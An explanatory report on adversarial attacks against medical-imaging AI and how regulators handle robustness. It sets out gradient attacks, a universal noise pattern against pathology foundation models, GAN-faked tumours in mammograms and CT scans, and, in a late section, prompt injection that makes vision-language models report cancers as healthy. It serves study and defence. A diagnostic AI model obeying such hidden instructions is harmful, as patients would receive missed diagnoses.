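# Adversarial robustness requirements for AI medical devices: image filtering, clinical validation and regulation

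## How diagnostic AI is regulated and how an altered image can fool it

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a digital scan of a tissue slide, and reports signs of disease to a clinician. Most of it uses neural networks, models that learn from many labelled examples to match patterns of pixels to diagnoses. Regulators treat such software as a medical device, so its maker must show that it works before selling it to hospitals. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and has authorised over 1,400 since 1995, most of them in radiology.

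A person can deliberately alter an image, often by less than the eye can notice, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer about it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and regulators also call the attack "model evasion". A model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving right answers on such images. One family of defences smooths, compresses or otherwise cleans every image before it reaches the model. But a maker proves a device safe and effective on images processed in one particular way, and a cleaning step changes the processing for every patient.

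### The path of an image

A CT scanner turns its measurements into a stack of grey-scale slices and saves them in DICOM, the file and network standard for medical images. It then sends them to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and delivers them to the radiologist's screen. The AI software also needs a copy, which hospitals deliver in different ways. At the University of California, San Francisco, the system in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* uses a router to send each scan to PACS and, separately, to an AI server. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, the scan goes to PACS first. PACS forwards it to a cloud server, which adds overlays to the stored study for the radiologist to check. The radiologists in *Research-based clinical deployment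 of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* selected the relevant images by hand and sent them to an AI server, and the results went back to PACS.

In all of these set-ups, the clinician sees the stored image, while the model receives a copy that software has already changed. The software routinely resizes the image to the dimensions the network accepts and normalises it by rescaling the brightness values to a standard range. In pathology, a whole-slide image, the digital scan of a complete glass slide, can run to billions of pixels, so software also cuts it into small tiles. Many pipelines also correct the stain colours towards a common reference, because laboratories' dyes differ in shade. In *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from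 around the world, advises makers to validate their data processing pipelines so that results are consistent and reproducible.

The radiologist sometimes sees the processed copy too. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI that reconstructs the CT image itself, and viewing software that can show the result beside the conventional version. A fault in the processing then also affects what the radiologist sees.

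An attacker can alter a scan at several points. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports that more than 90% of healthcare institutions use PACS and that many of these systems lack modern security features. Altering a scan before it reaches the PACS archive changes both the radiologist's copy and the model's. Altering it between the archive and the AI server changes only the model's copy, so the radiologist sees a wrong AI result beside an unaltered image that doesn't explain the error. A pattern added early also has to survive resizing and normalisation, while one added after those steps reaches the model unchanged.

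*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) analyses a simplified hospital process in which AI looks for tumours on a scan and physicians interpret the output. The paper rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings. A model that is not robust scored 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in the exercise, against 5 for a hardware failure. The score is high mainly because a missed tumour looks just like a healthy patient in the output, which makes the failure hard for a clinician to notice. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they assume that nobody is attacking the system.

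### What an adversarial example is

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The clean image $x$ is a list of pixel values, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the correct diagnosis. The attacker chooses $\delta$, a list of changes with one number for each pixel. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the attacker wants it as large as possible. The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale, $\epsilon = 2$ lets each pixel go up or down by at most two levels. The attack succeeds if the model's answer for $x+\delta$ is no longer $y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one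 specific wrong answer, such as "benign" for a malignant tumour, and minimises the loss measured against that answer.

Trying every possible $\delta$ would take too long, so the attacker borrows a calculation from training. Engineers train a neural network by calculating how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's internal weights, then adjusting the weights accordingly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels. The result, called the gradient, has one number per pixel, whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack based on the gradient, the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in one step, brightening pixels where the gradient is positive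 and darkening them where it is negative. Projected gradient descent, a stronger successor, takes many small steps. After each one, it recalculates the gradient and brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit.

Both methods are white-box attacks, which need the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker lacks these, but one who can submit images and read the model's output probabilities can estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different images. An attacker without even that access can use a transfer attack, which involves building a substitute model for the same task and creating adversarial examples that fool it, since these often fool the target model too. Dong and colleagues consider black-box attacks closest to the conditions a deployed diagnostic system would face, and they think the most likely motive is money, above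 all from insurance fraud.

The budget $\epsilon$ is a convention that lets researchers compare attacks, but it leaves out other kinds of changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues for a broader threat model, pointing out that most tests on chest X-rays define the attack directly in terms of pixels. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a device is robust has no definite meaning. Mercolli and colleagues propose that manufacturers include the threat model in the definition of a device's scope.

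### Why tiny changes add up

A toy model shows why these attacks are powerful. It takes an image of 10,000 pixels (100 by 100), multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tumour". Half of the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. One patient's scan scores +5, so the model correctly flags it.

Now the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 100, from +5 to −95, and the output no longer shows a tumour. Changing 501 pixels would have been enough. On an image of four pixels, the same attack would have lowered the score by only 0.04, too little to change the output.

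Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that an attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The attack's total effect therefore grows in proportion to the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The limit was large, at a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

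Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel in the toy image goes up or down by one level. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift in the score is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The score typically ends up around +4 or +6, so the model still flags the scan. The probability that random noise pushes the score below zero is roughly one in three and a half million. The attacker's shift was 100 times the typical random one, and 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that this square-root gap holds for linear models in general. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear models, provided the boundary between the two diagnoses is nearly flat around the image.

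Because of this gap, a model can pass every test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples. The same kind of network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Random noise can, however, help detect attacks on medical images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska added slight random noise to chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. The models' predictions for clean images barely changed, while those for attacked images shifted markedly, usually back towards the right answer. A check based on the size of the shift flagged 94.8% of attacked images on average and 3.0% of clean ones. The trial used four older, standard attacks. An adaptive attack, designed to get past a known defence, would be a harder test.

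Ordinary variation between scanners is systematic, but it is not designed to fool the model. If a new scanner renders every image one level brighter, the toy model's score does not change, because its positive and negative weights cancel. Real models are not balanced this way, and a new scanner or a different dye can lower accuracy for a whole hospital. IMDRF therefore advises makers to use data that cover the relevant equipment and its settings. Good results across many scanners are evidence that a model can handle ordinary variation, but little evidence that it can withstand the worst change available within $\epsilon$.

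Researchers dispute how far the toy model explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found it false. The network was considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The toy model's arithmetic is therefore exact for linear models but only an intuition for deep ones. The gradient attacks do not depend on this arithmetic and work on both kinds of model.

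### Medical devices and the rules that apply to them

Only a subset of health software counts as a medical device, and the distinction depends mostly on the software's purpose (IMDRF, 2025). Device regulators do not review hospital billing or appointment systems, for example. According to the US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that processes or analyses a medical image for a medical purpose remains a device, and "processing" includes enhancing or manipulating the image. The FDA is lenient towards a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but not if the program also analyses the image.

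That document is guidance. Manufacturers are legally bound by statutes and the regulations that agencies make under them, but not by guidance. In guidance, an agency explains how it currently interprets the law and what evidence it hopes to see. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and that a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The manufacturer must still persuade the agency, so few ignore guidance lightly. Agencies can also change guidance quickly. The FDA issued one version of this document on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, from the legal news site JD Supra, reported that the FDA also withdrew its edition of an IMDRF text on clinical evaluation that month.

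Standards are technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices. They are voluntary, but if a regulator recognises one, following it becomes an accepted way to show that a product meets part of the law. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, gives the example of a companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning, which the FDA has recognised. Hill adds that medical device regulations often predate the wide use of AI and do not deal with it specifically, which leaves much of the detail to guidance and standards. IMDRF's documents are further removed from law, offering common principles that each country may choose to adopt.

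### Intended use and clinical validation

How much evidence a maker needs depends on what it claims the device can do. These claims make up the intended use, and regulators look for them in marketing material and on websites as well as in the official file. Hill contrasts software that prompts a radiologist to look at possible lesions with software that finds the lesions and draws up a treatment plan unaided. Both could use a similar model, but the second claim needs far more evidence.

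In device regulation, "validation" means objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. Machine-learning engineers often use the same word for a stage of tuning a model during development, which causes confusion. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) splits the evaluation into three parts, and European Commission guidance uses the same three. For software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, the first part, valid clinical association, is whether the thing it measures is associated with pneumonia. Analytical validation is whether the software turns input into output correctly and reliably. Clinical validation is whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients, in actual care. Clinical validation concerns the finished device, with its users and workflow, so a good test score for the model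 alone is not enough.

Two of the usual measures are sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the software examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. If it flags 94 of those 100, its sensitivity is 94%. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. The maker can raise one measure while lowering the other by moving the threshold score above which the software flags pneumonia. For patients whose scores lie close to the threshold, a slight change in the input, whether from an attacker or the maker's own processing, can change the result in either direction.

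Makers usually develop the software, freeze it, validate the frozen version and submit it for review. According to Hill, a significant later update means another review. The 94% and 90% figures therefore apply to the whole frozen chain, from resizing to threshold. Resizing and normalisation already alter nearly every pixel, but those steps were part of the product when the maker gathered its evidence.

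If the maker now adds a smoothing filter to blunt adversarial examples, the image in PACS, the radiologist's view and the intended use all stay the same. But the model receives a different input for every patient, including the great majority whose images nobody has attacked. The existing performance figures may still hold, but the filter could also remove faint signs of disease. Dong and colleagues consider this risk greater for medical images than for ordinary photographs because the region that shows disease often covers only a few pixels. If the maker leaves the filter out, the figures still hold, but they describe performance only on images that no one has tampered with.

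Under IMDRF guidance, a maker's clinical evidence can be existing data for the same intended use, existing data for a different use if the maker can justify the extrapolation, or new clinical data. IMDRF's 2026 draft lists adversarial attacks among the conditions makers can include when they test a model's robustness. Neither document specifies what a maker must do when a defence against such attacks alters the images behind its clinical evidence. Regulation might forbid the change, allow it with new evidence, or leave it to the maker's own documented judgement.

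## One noise pattern against seven pathology models

Many AI tools in pathology now share a component called a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on very many slide images. The model turns a patch, or tile, of a whole-slide image into a list of numbers called features. A developer trains a much smaller classifier to turn the features into an answer, such as "tumour" or "healthy tissue". One foundation model can feed dozens of these classifiers, so an attack that spoils its features could spoil the answers of all of them.

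Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, designed a single noise pattern, 224 by 224 pixels, that an attacker can add unchanged to any patch. They used one foundation model to design it, and it lowered the accuracy of that model and six others.

### How the pattern works

The gradient attacks described earlier raise the model's loss, so the attacker has to know the correct diagnosis. Wang and colleagues' attack does without it. Their program compares the features of a clean patch, $f$, with the features of the same patch plus the pattern, $f'$, and pushes the two apart. It measures their closeness by cosine similarity:

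$$\cos(f, f') = \frac{f \cdot f'}{\|f\|\,\|f'\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The program looks for the pattern that makes this value as low as possible across all the training patches, without changing any pixel by more than 20 levels out of 255.

The program trained the noise pattern on only 900 patches of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour. It started from a blank pattern and adjusted it by projected gradient descent, five patches at a time, with gradients from a foundation model called UNI2-h. Ten passes through the patches, or 1,800 adjustments, took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training on the full set of 100,000 patches gave no significant improvement.

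Two techniques helped the pattern work on models other than UNI2-h. At each step, the program masked about half of the pattern at random. It also ignored the part of the gradient that runs through the model's attention mechanism, which relates distant parts of an image. Without them, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models, because it relied on features that only UNI2-h has.

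### What it did to the models

For each foundation model, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean patches and then tested it on patches from 50 other patients. The pattern cut accuracy with UNI2-h from 97.37% to 12.27%, about the same as guessing among nine classes. With Virchow2, which was not used to design the pattern, accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52%. With Prov-GigaPath, it fell from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise with the same limit of 20 levels had almost no effect on any of the seven models, which is consistent with the square-root gap between random and deliberate changes.

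The pattern also worked on tissue unlike anything in its training set. On six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, the 2025 paper reports a drop of about 20% in every model. The expanded journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives a much wider range for the same collection, from 16.1% to 51.6%. It adds four datasets, including one of gastric tissue on which accuracy fell to as low as about 14%.

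Foote, Asif and colleagues had already made a universal pattern in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2021). Their pattern caused a tumour classifier to miss 319 of 376 tumour patches it had previously classified correctly, but they designed and tested it on the same network. The new finding is that the pattern transferred between models, although "seven models" somewhat overstates its breadth. Two of the seven come from Paige and three from Bioptimus, so the models represent four developers.

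An attacker who knows more about the target can design a narrower pattern. Wang and colleagues compared their universal pattern with one made for a single patch and one made for a single tissue class. They tested all three on UNI2-h, which scored 97.37% without an attack.

| Attack | Accuracy on the patches used to design it | Accuracy on new patches |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern per patch | 0.00% | 95.00% |
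| One pattern per tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One pattern for everything | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The 95% in the top row means that a pattern made for one patch does nothing to other patches. This gives a patient little protection, because an attacker with a copy of the patient's slide and access to the model can calculate a new pattern for each patch and make every answer wrong. An attacker who will not see the slide in advance would use the universal pattern.

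An attacker who uses the universal pattern can't choose the error. The pattern spreads the classifier's confidence over the wrong classes without favouring any, so it can't reliably turn "malignant" into "benign". Insurance fraud, which Dong and colleagues consider the most likely motive, usually requires a particular wrong answer. A pattern that makes the software fail on many slides is better suited to sabotage or extortion, and a laboratory would have a good chance of noticing the failures.

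### How large a change is 20 levels?

Twenty brightness levels out of 255 is about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large for medical imaging. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, an ε of 0.004, or about one level, can cut a model's accuracy on CT scans to 25.6%. Foote and colleagues fooled their classifier on every image with a limit of half a level, the smallest change that alters a stored pixel. Research on general-purpose models that process both images and text uses larger limits. *Seeing No Evil* (2026), for example, uses 16 levels by default and also tests 8 and 32.

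The comparison is not entirely fair to Wang and colleagues, because fooling a model with one universal pattern is harder than fooling it with a pattern made for a single image. A large noise budget does not guarantee a strong attack, either. In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), the one-step fast gradient sign method lowered pathology models' accuracy by 14% at most at ε = 0.1, which is above Wang and colleagues' limit. Accuracy in the same benchmark fell more on tasks with many classes than on yes-or-no tasks, so a nine-class test probably makes an attack look more damaging than a test of "tumour or no tumour" would.

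It is less clear whether a pathologist would notice the change. Wang and colleagues call the altered patches "visually almost indistinguishable" from the originals and print examples side by side, but in the journal version they write that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on the patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas. In a very small test, Foote and colleagues showed a pathologist 20 tumour patches and their attacked versions, each twice. The pathologist recognised 17 and 18 of the clean patches as tumour in the two viewings, and 18 of the attacked ones both times. However, those attacks were much fainter than 20 levels.

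### Transformers and convolutional networks

In 2022, it seemed that the choice of network might solve much of the problem. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and builds up from edges and textures to larger features. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and uses attention to relate each square to all the others. The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer to tell three subtypes of kidney cancer apart, then tested both on images from 249 patients at another hospital. They scored the models by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

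On clean images, the ResNet scored 0.960 and the transformer 0.958. Under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.0015, the ResNet fell to 0.429, which is worse than guessing, and the transformer fell to 0.827. A larger convolutional network with more training data did no better than the ResNet, so size and data don't seem to explain the transformer's advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer had smaller gradients and that its features separated the subtypes more clearly. They recommended that any large-scale rollout of AI in pathology rely on transformers because of their "inherent protection".

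All seven models that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' main test are vision transformers, the type of model Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had found more robust than a ResNet. Most of the disagreement comes from ε. Wang and colleagues' limit was 0.078, about 50 times the 0.0015 in the kidney cancer test. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried ε = 0.1 on individual patches, the transformer's advantage almost vanished. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 64.00% of patches against the ResNet and 60.89% against the transformer, and the transformer did slightly worse in three of the five attacks they ran at that strength. They gave these results little weight because they considered 0.1 to be at the threshold of human perception. However, their own observer test, with one doctor and three patches, had put the threshold at 0.13 for attacks on the transformer and 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet,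 both above Wang and colleagues' limit.

The weak attacks would be hard to carry out in a hospital. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.0015 is less than 0.4 of a brightness level, so saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase the attack. An attacker would have to alter the image inside the AI software, after it has opened the file. A change of 20 levels would survive saving. The transformer's advantage is clearest against the weak attacks.

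The universal pattern also works against convolutional networks. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues tested it, without adapting it, on two convolutional pathology models, KimiaNet and CSCO. On The Cancer Genome Atlas, KimiaNet fell from 87.21% to 57.51% and CSCO from 51.03% to 11.59%. These drops of about 30 and 39 points are within the range for the foundation models. They may understate how vulnerable convolutional networks are, since the pattern was designed on a transformer, a different kind of network.

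In the most recent comparison, foundation models still generally beat ResNets. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models and two ResNets with eleven kinds of image change, searching for the worst version of each within a limit. Scores were AUROCs averaged over rising strengths of each change. Rotation, blur and cropping did little harm, with scores of about 0.8 to 1.0, while stain changes gave 0.6 to 0.75. Pixel-level changes such as noise and compression lowered scores to 0.4 to 0.6, roughly the level of guessing. Larger models did better, but the benefit levelled off at 300 to 600 million parameters.

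Virchow2 was consistently among the most robust models in that benchmark, ahead of the larger Prov-GigaPath. Wang and colleagues' noise pattern reversed that order, with Virchow2 at 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath at 48.69%. A manufacturer choosing a foundation model for its robustness score therefore depends on which attack was used to measure it.

### From patches to whole slides

Diagnostic software does more than label single patches as fat or mucus. It combines hundreds or thousands of patches into one result for the slide, so errors on single patches might cancel out. Averaging did not protect the ResNet in the kidney cancer study, where each patient's score was an average over patches, but that attack was calculated separately for each patch, with full access to the model.

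Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, attacked three models that produce features for the whole slide: CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN. The attacker has the foundation model's parameters but doesn't know which diagnostic task the hospital uses it for. The method alters a few selected patches to move the slide's features as far as possible. Changing 0.1% of the patches (10 on a slide of 10,000) lowered accuracy by up to 20%. The number of altered patches and the choice of attack method mattered more than the size of the change to each pixel. CHIEF was the most robust, though its performance still fell substantially. Unlike a universal pattern, this attack has to be calculated separately for every slide.

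The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues left whole slides for later work. The journal version tests one system, SlideChat, which answers questions about a slide. The researchers designed a new noise pattern using the model that reads patches for SlideChat, then added it to the patches of each slide. Accuracy at predicting oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Accuracy over all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions "accumulate" as the system combines patches. The average drop of five points is weak support for that, especially as the attack was designed with full access to the part that reads the images. SlideChat was also wrong nearly half the time before the attack, so it does not represent a validated device well.

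### Are regulated products exposed?

Wang and colleagues infer from the attack's transfer between models that an attacker could compromise proprietary diagnostic systems, including "potentially FDA-regulated" ones, without access to their models. They call for mandatory robustness tests before deployment. They did not test an FDA-authorised product in either version of their paper.

The inference may be too cautious for some products, because all seven models can be downloaded. If a manufacturer builds on one of them, an attacker can study the product's main component directly, which is more access than the transfer tests assumed. For a product with its own network, the evidence is that the noise transferred between models from four developers and to two convolutional models. This makes a weakness plausible, but only testing the product would show how large it is.

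The experiments also don't test how hard it would be to get the pattern into the image. Wang and colleagues added it to patches that software had already cut out and, in the main test, colour-corrected. Someone tampering with a stored slide image would have to repeat the pattern across it, aligned with the product's patch grid and at the right magnification. The pattern would then have to survive stain correction and any compression. An attacker with access to the AI software could avoid these steps, but might find it easier to change the result directly. The journal version also describes a hypothetical physical route, in which a supplier's coverslips carry the pattern into the scanner. In all these cases the pathologist can still read the slide independently, which Wang and colleagues call the ultimate safeguard.

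The evidence for requiring some kind of robustness test is stronger than the evidence about particular products. The models scored about 97% on clean patches and their scores barely changed under random noise, so they would have passed ordinary testing. The attack that exposed their weakness took 13 minutes to prepare. But a mandatory test needs a fixed ε, a description of the attacker and a pass mark, and these choices can determine the outcome. A rule based on the 2022 results, with ε at 0.0015, would have steered makers towards vision transformers and missed those models' weakness at 20 levels.

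Testing against one published pattern would not be enough either. The 2025 paper includes no tests of defences, but the journal version includes several. One defence was robustness tokens, extra trained inputs meant to keep a transformer's features stable. They raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and they lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%. A small network trained to detect the pattern caught 99.66% of attacked images and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of clean ones. A smoothing filter largely restored accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply again when the researchers redesigned the pattern with the filter in place.

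## Attacks on mammograms and CT scans

The noise that Wang and colleagues added to pathology slides leaves the tissue looking roughly the same. In radiology, researchers have also added tumours to images or removed them, and have hidden written instructions in scans for models that can read text. A convincing false tumour misleads the radiologist as well as the model, whereas noise and hidden text mislead only the model.

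### Adding and removing cancer in mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. "Adversarial" in the name refers only to this training. The generator produces images and the discriminator scores how real they look. Training alternates between the two until the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones.

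The team trained one generator to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and another to make healthy ones look cancerous. In simplified form, the first generator minimises

$$-D\big(G(y)\big) + \frac{\|G(y)-y\|^2}{\|y\|^2}$$

where $y$ is a real mammogram showing cancer, $G(y)$ is the altered version and $D$ is the discriminator's score, which is high for images that resemble real healthy mammograms. The first term rewards a healthy appearance. The second penalises any departure from the original, so most of the breast stays as it was. There is no $\epsilon$ here, and a pixel can change by any amount if the result looks like real tissue.

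The team attacked a diagnostic model it had built from the mammograms of 1,284 women. The model correctly flagged 44 of 74 test images with cancer and correctly cleared 319 of 364 without. On the altered versions, its answer changed for 42 of the 44 (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 (65.5%), or 69.1% overall. Removing signs of cancer may have worked better than adding them partly because the model already tended to classify images as healthy, having missed 30 cancers in the unaltered images. The attack also had an advantage that an outsider could not easily get, because the discriminator began as a copy of the diagnostic model and the generator therefore trained against something close to its target.

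Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Experience didn't seem to help, as the reader with 14 years of it scored 29% and the one with 7 years scored 71%. Next, the radiologists studied 100 originals beside their altered versions and judged 440 new images. Two improved, from 35% to 51% and from 51% to 65%. Two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. The reader who reached 65% also accepted fewer real mammograms as real, down from 65% to 49%.

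Zhou and colleagues suggest that hospitals could tolerate some extra false alarms, since rechecking an image takes little effort. Whether they could depends on how rare altered images are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms are altered, and the hospital relies on the reader who did best after the training, catching 70% of the fakes and accepting 95% of the real images. That reader would catch 7 fakes and raise about 500 false alarms.

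### Tumours in CT scans

A tumour on a CT scan extends through many slices, which makes it hard to fake by hand. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) automated this in *CT-GAN*. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap so that it fits the surrounding tissue. The GAN fills it with a tumour if trained on cancerous samples, or with healthy tissue if trained on healthy ones. The software then adds noise to match the scanner's own and puts the cube back. In an authorised test at a hospital, the team also showed that an intruder could intercept scans on the internal network.

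Three radiologists read 80 lung scans without knowing that some had been altered. Thirty scans had fake tumours added, 30 had real tumours removed and 20 were unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. They thought a third of the fake tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The only oddity they reported was some noise near one removed tumour.

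Even after the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours in a second trial of 20 scans. These figures are imprecise because the trial had only five scans of each kind, so 60% is 9 readings out of 15. A warning probably helps less with removals because there is nothing left on the scan to inspect.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested the lung cancer model that won a million-dollar competition in 2017. They write that the attack fooled it on every altered patient, but their results table shows slightly lower success rates. Counted by patient, the model missed the removed cancer in 26 of 30 cases, and the radiologists missed it in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90% rather than 94%.

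The team's cruder method, software that pasted real tumours into healthy scans, did not work. A radiologist who knew about the tampering identified all ten fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. In 2019, a convincing fake therefore required a purpose-built GAN. General-purpose tools can now produce convincing X-rays, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or a model called RoentGen. Only 41% noticed the fakes unprompted. Once told about the fakes, the radiologists sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy. Those X-rays were wholly artificial, so a hospital radiologist could compare them with the patient's earlier images. That comparison would be less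 help against an altered scan of the right patient.

### Instructions hidden in the image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can read text inside an image, so an attacker can write an instruction there, a technique known as prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

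| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The right-hand column combines instructions written in the image, in the image before it and in the accompanying text. Lettering too faint or too small for a person to notice easily was about as harmful as large, clear lettering for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering worked much less well on the Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and both together. None of these measures protected three of the models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

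Newer models remained vulnerable. *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) also used 18 cancer cases. Its injected instructions succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-5, 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 38%, the lowest rate, on MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting false statements on screen in videos of operations. With the text visible throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models tested, fell from 0.80 to 0.50. A smaller test on detecting bleeding disguised the text as information from the equipment. This cut the accuracy of GPT-o4-mini-high from 0.80 to 0.50, as much as undisguised text did, but barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

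An attacker can use hidden text without access to the model's parameters or any gradient calculation. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that on large models this method has advantages over gradient attacks and takes little computing power. It also lets the attacker choose the error, unlike Wang and colleagues' universal pattern. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays with misleading text and with misleading visual context. When text changed a model's answer, the new answer was the one the text suggested in 74.6% of cases, compared with 17.6% for visual context. The text in that benchmark accompanied the X-ray and was not hidden in it, but the result is consistent with *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026), which found that text dominates these models' decisions even when the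 image contains the evidence.

A conventional classifier that only turns pixels into a score can't follow a written instruction, so the attack matters for products built on vision-language models. The models Clusmann and colleagues tested diagnosed poorly even without the attack, missing 17% to 41% of conspicuous cancers.

### What a filter could remove

A smoothing filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This partly cancels the small upward and downward changes in faint noise, while features much larger than the averaging window remain.

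The false tumours in the CT study averaged 14.4 mm across, and the real ones measured 10 to 16 mm, so a filter strong enough to erase the false ones would erase real ones as well. Making the model more robust would not help either, because it already correctly classifies what the image shows. Zhou and colleagues' model scored an AUROC of 0.82 on real mammograms and 0.94 on altered ones, counting "cancer" as the right answer wherever the generator had added a tumour. The defender instead has to establish whether someone changed the image, for example by checking a digital signature from the scanner.

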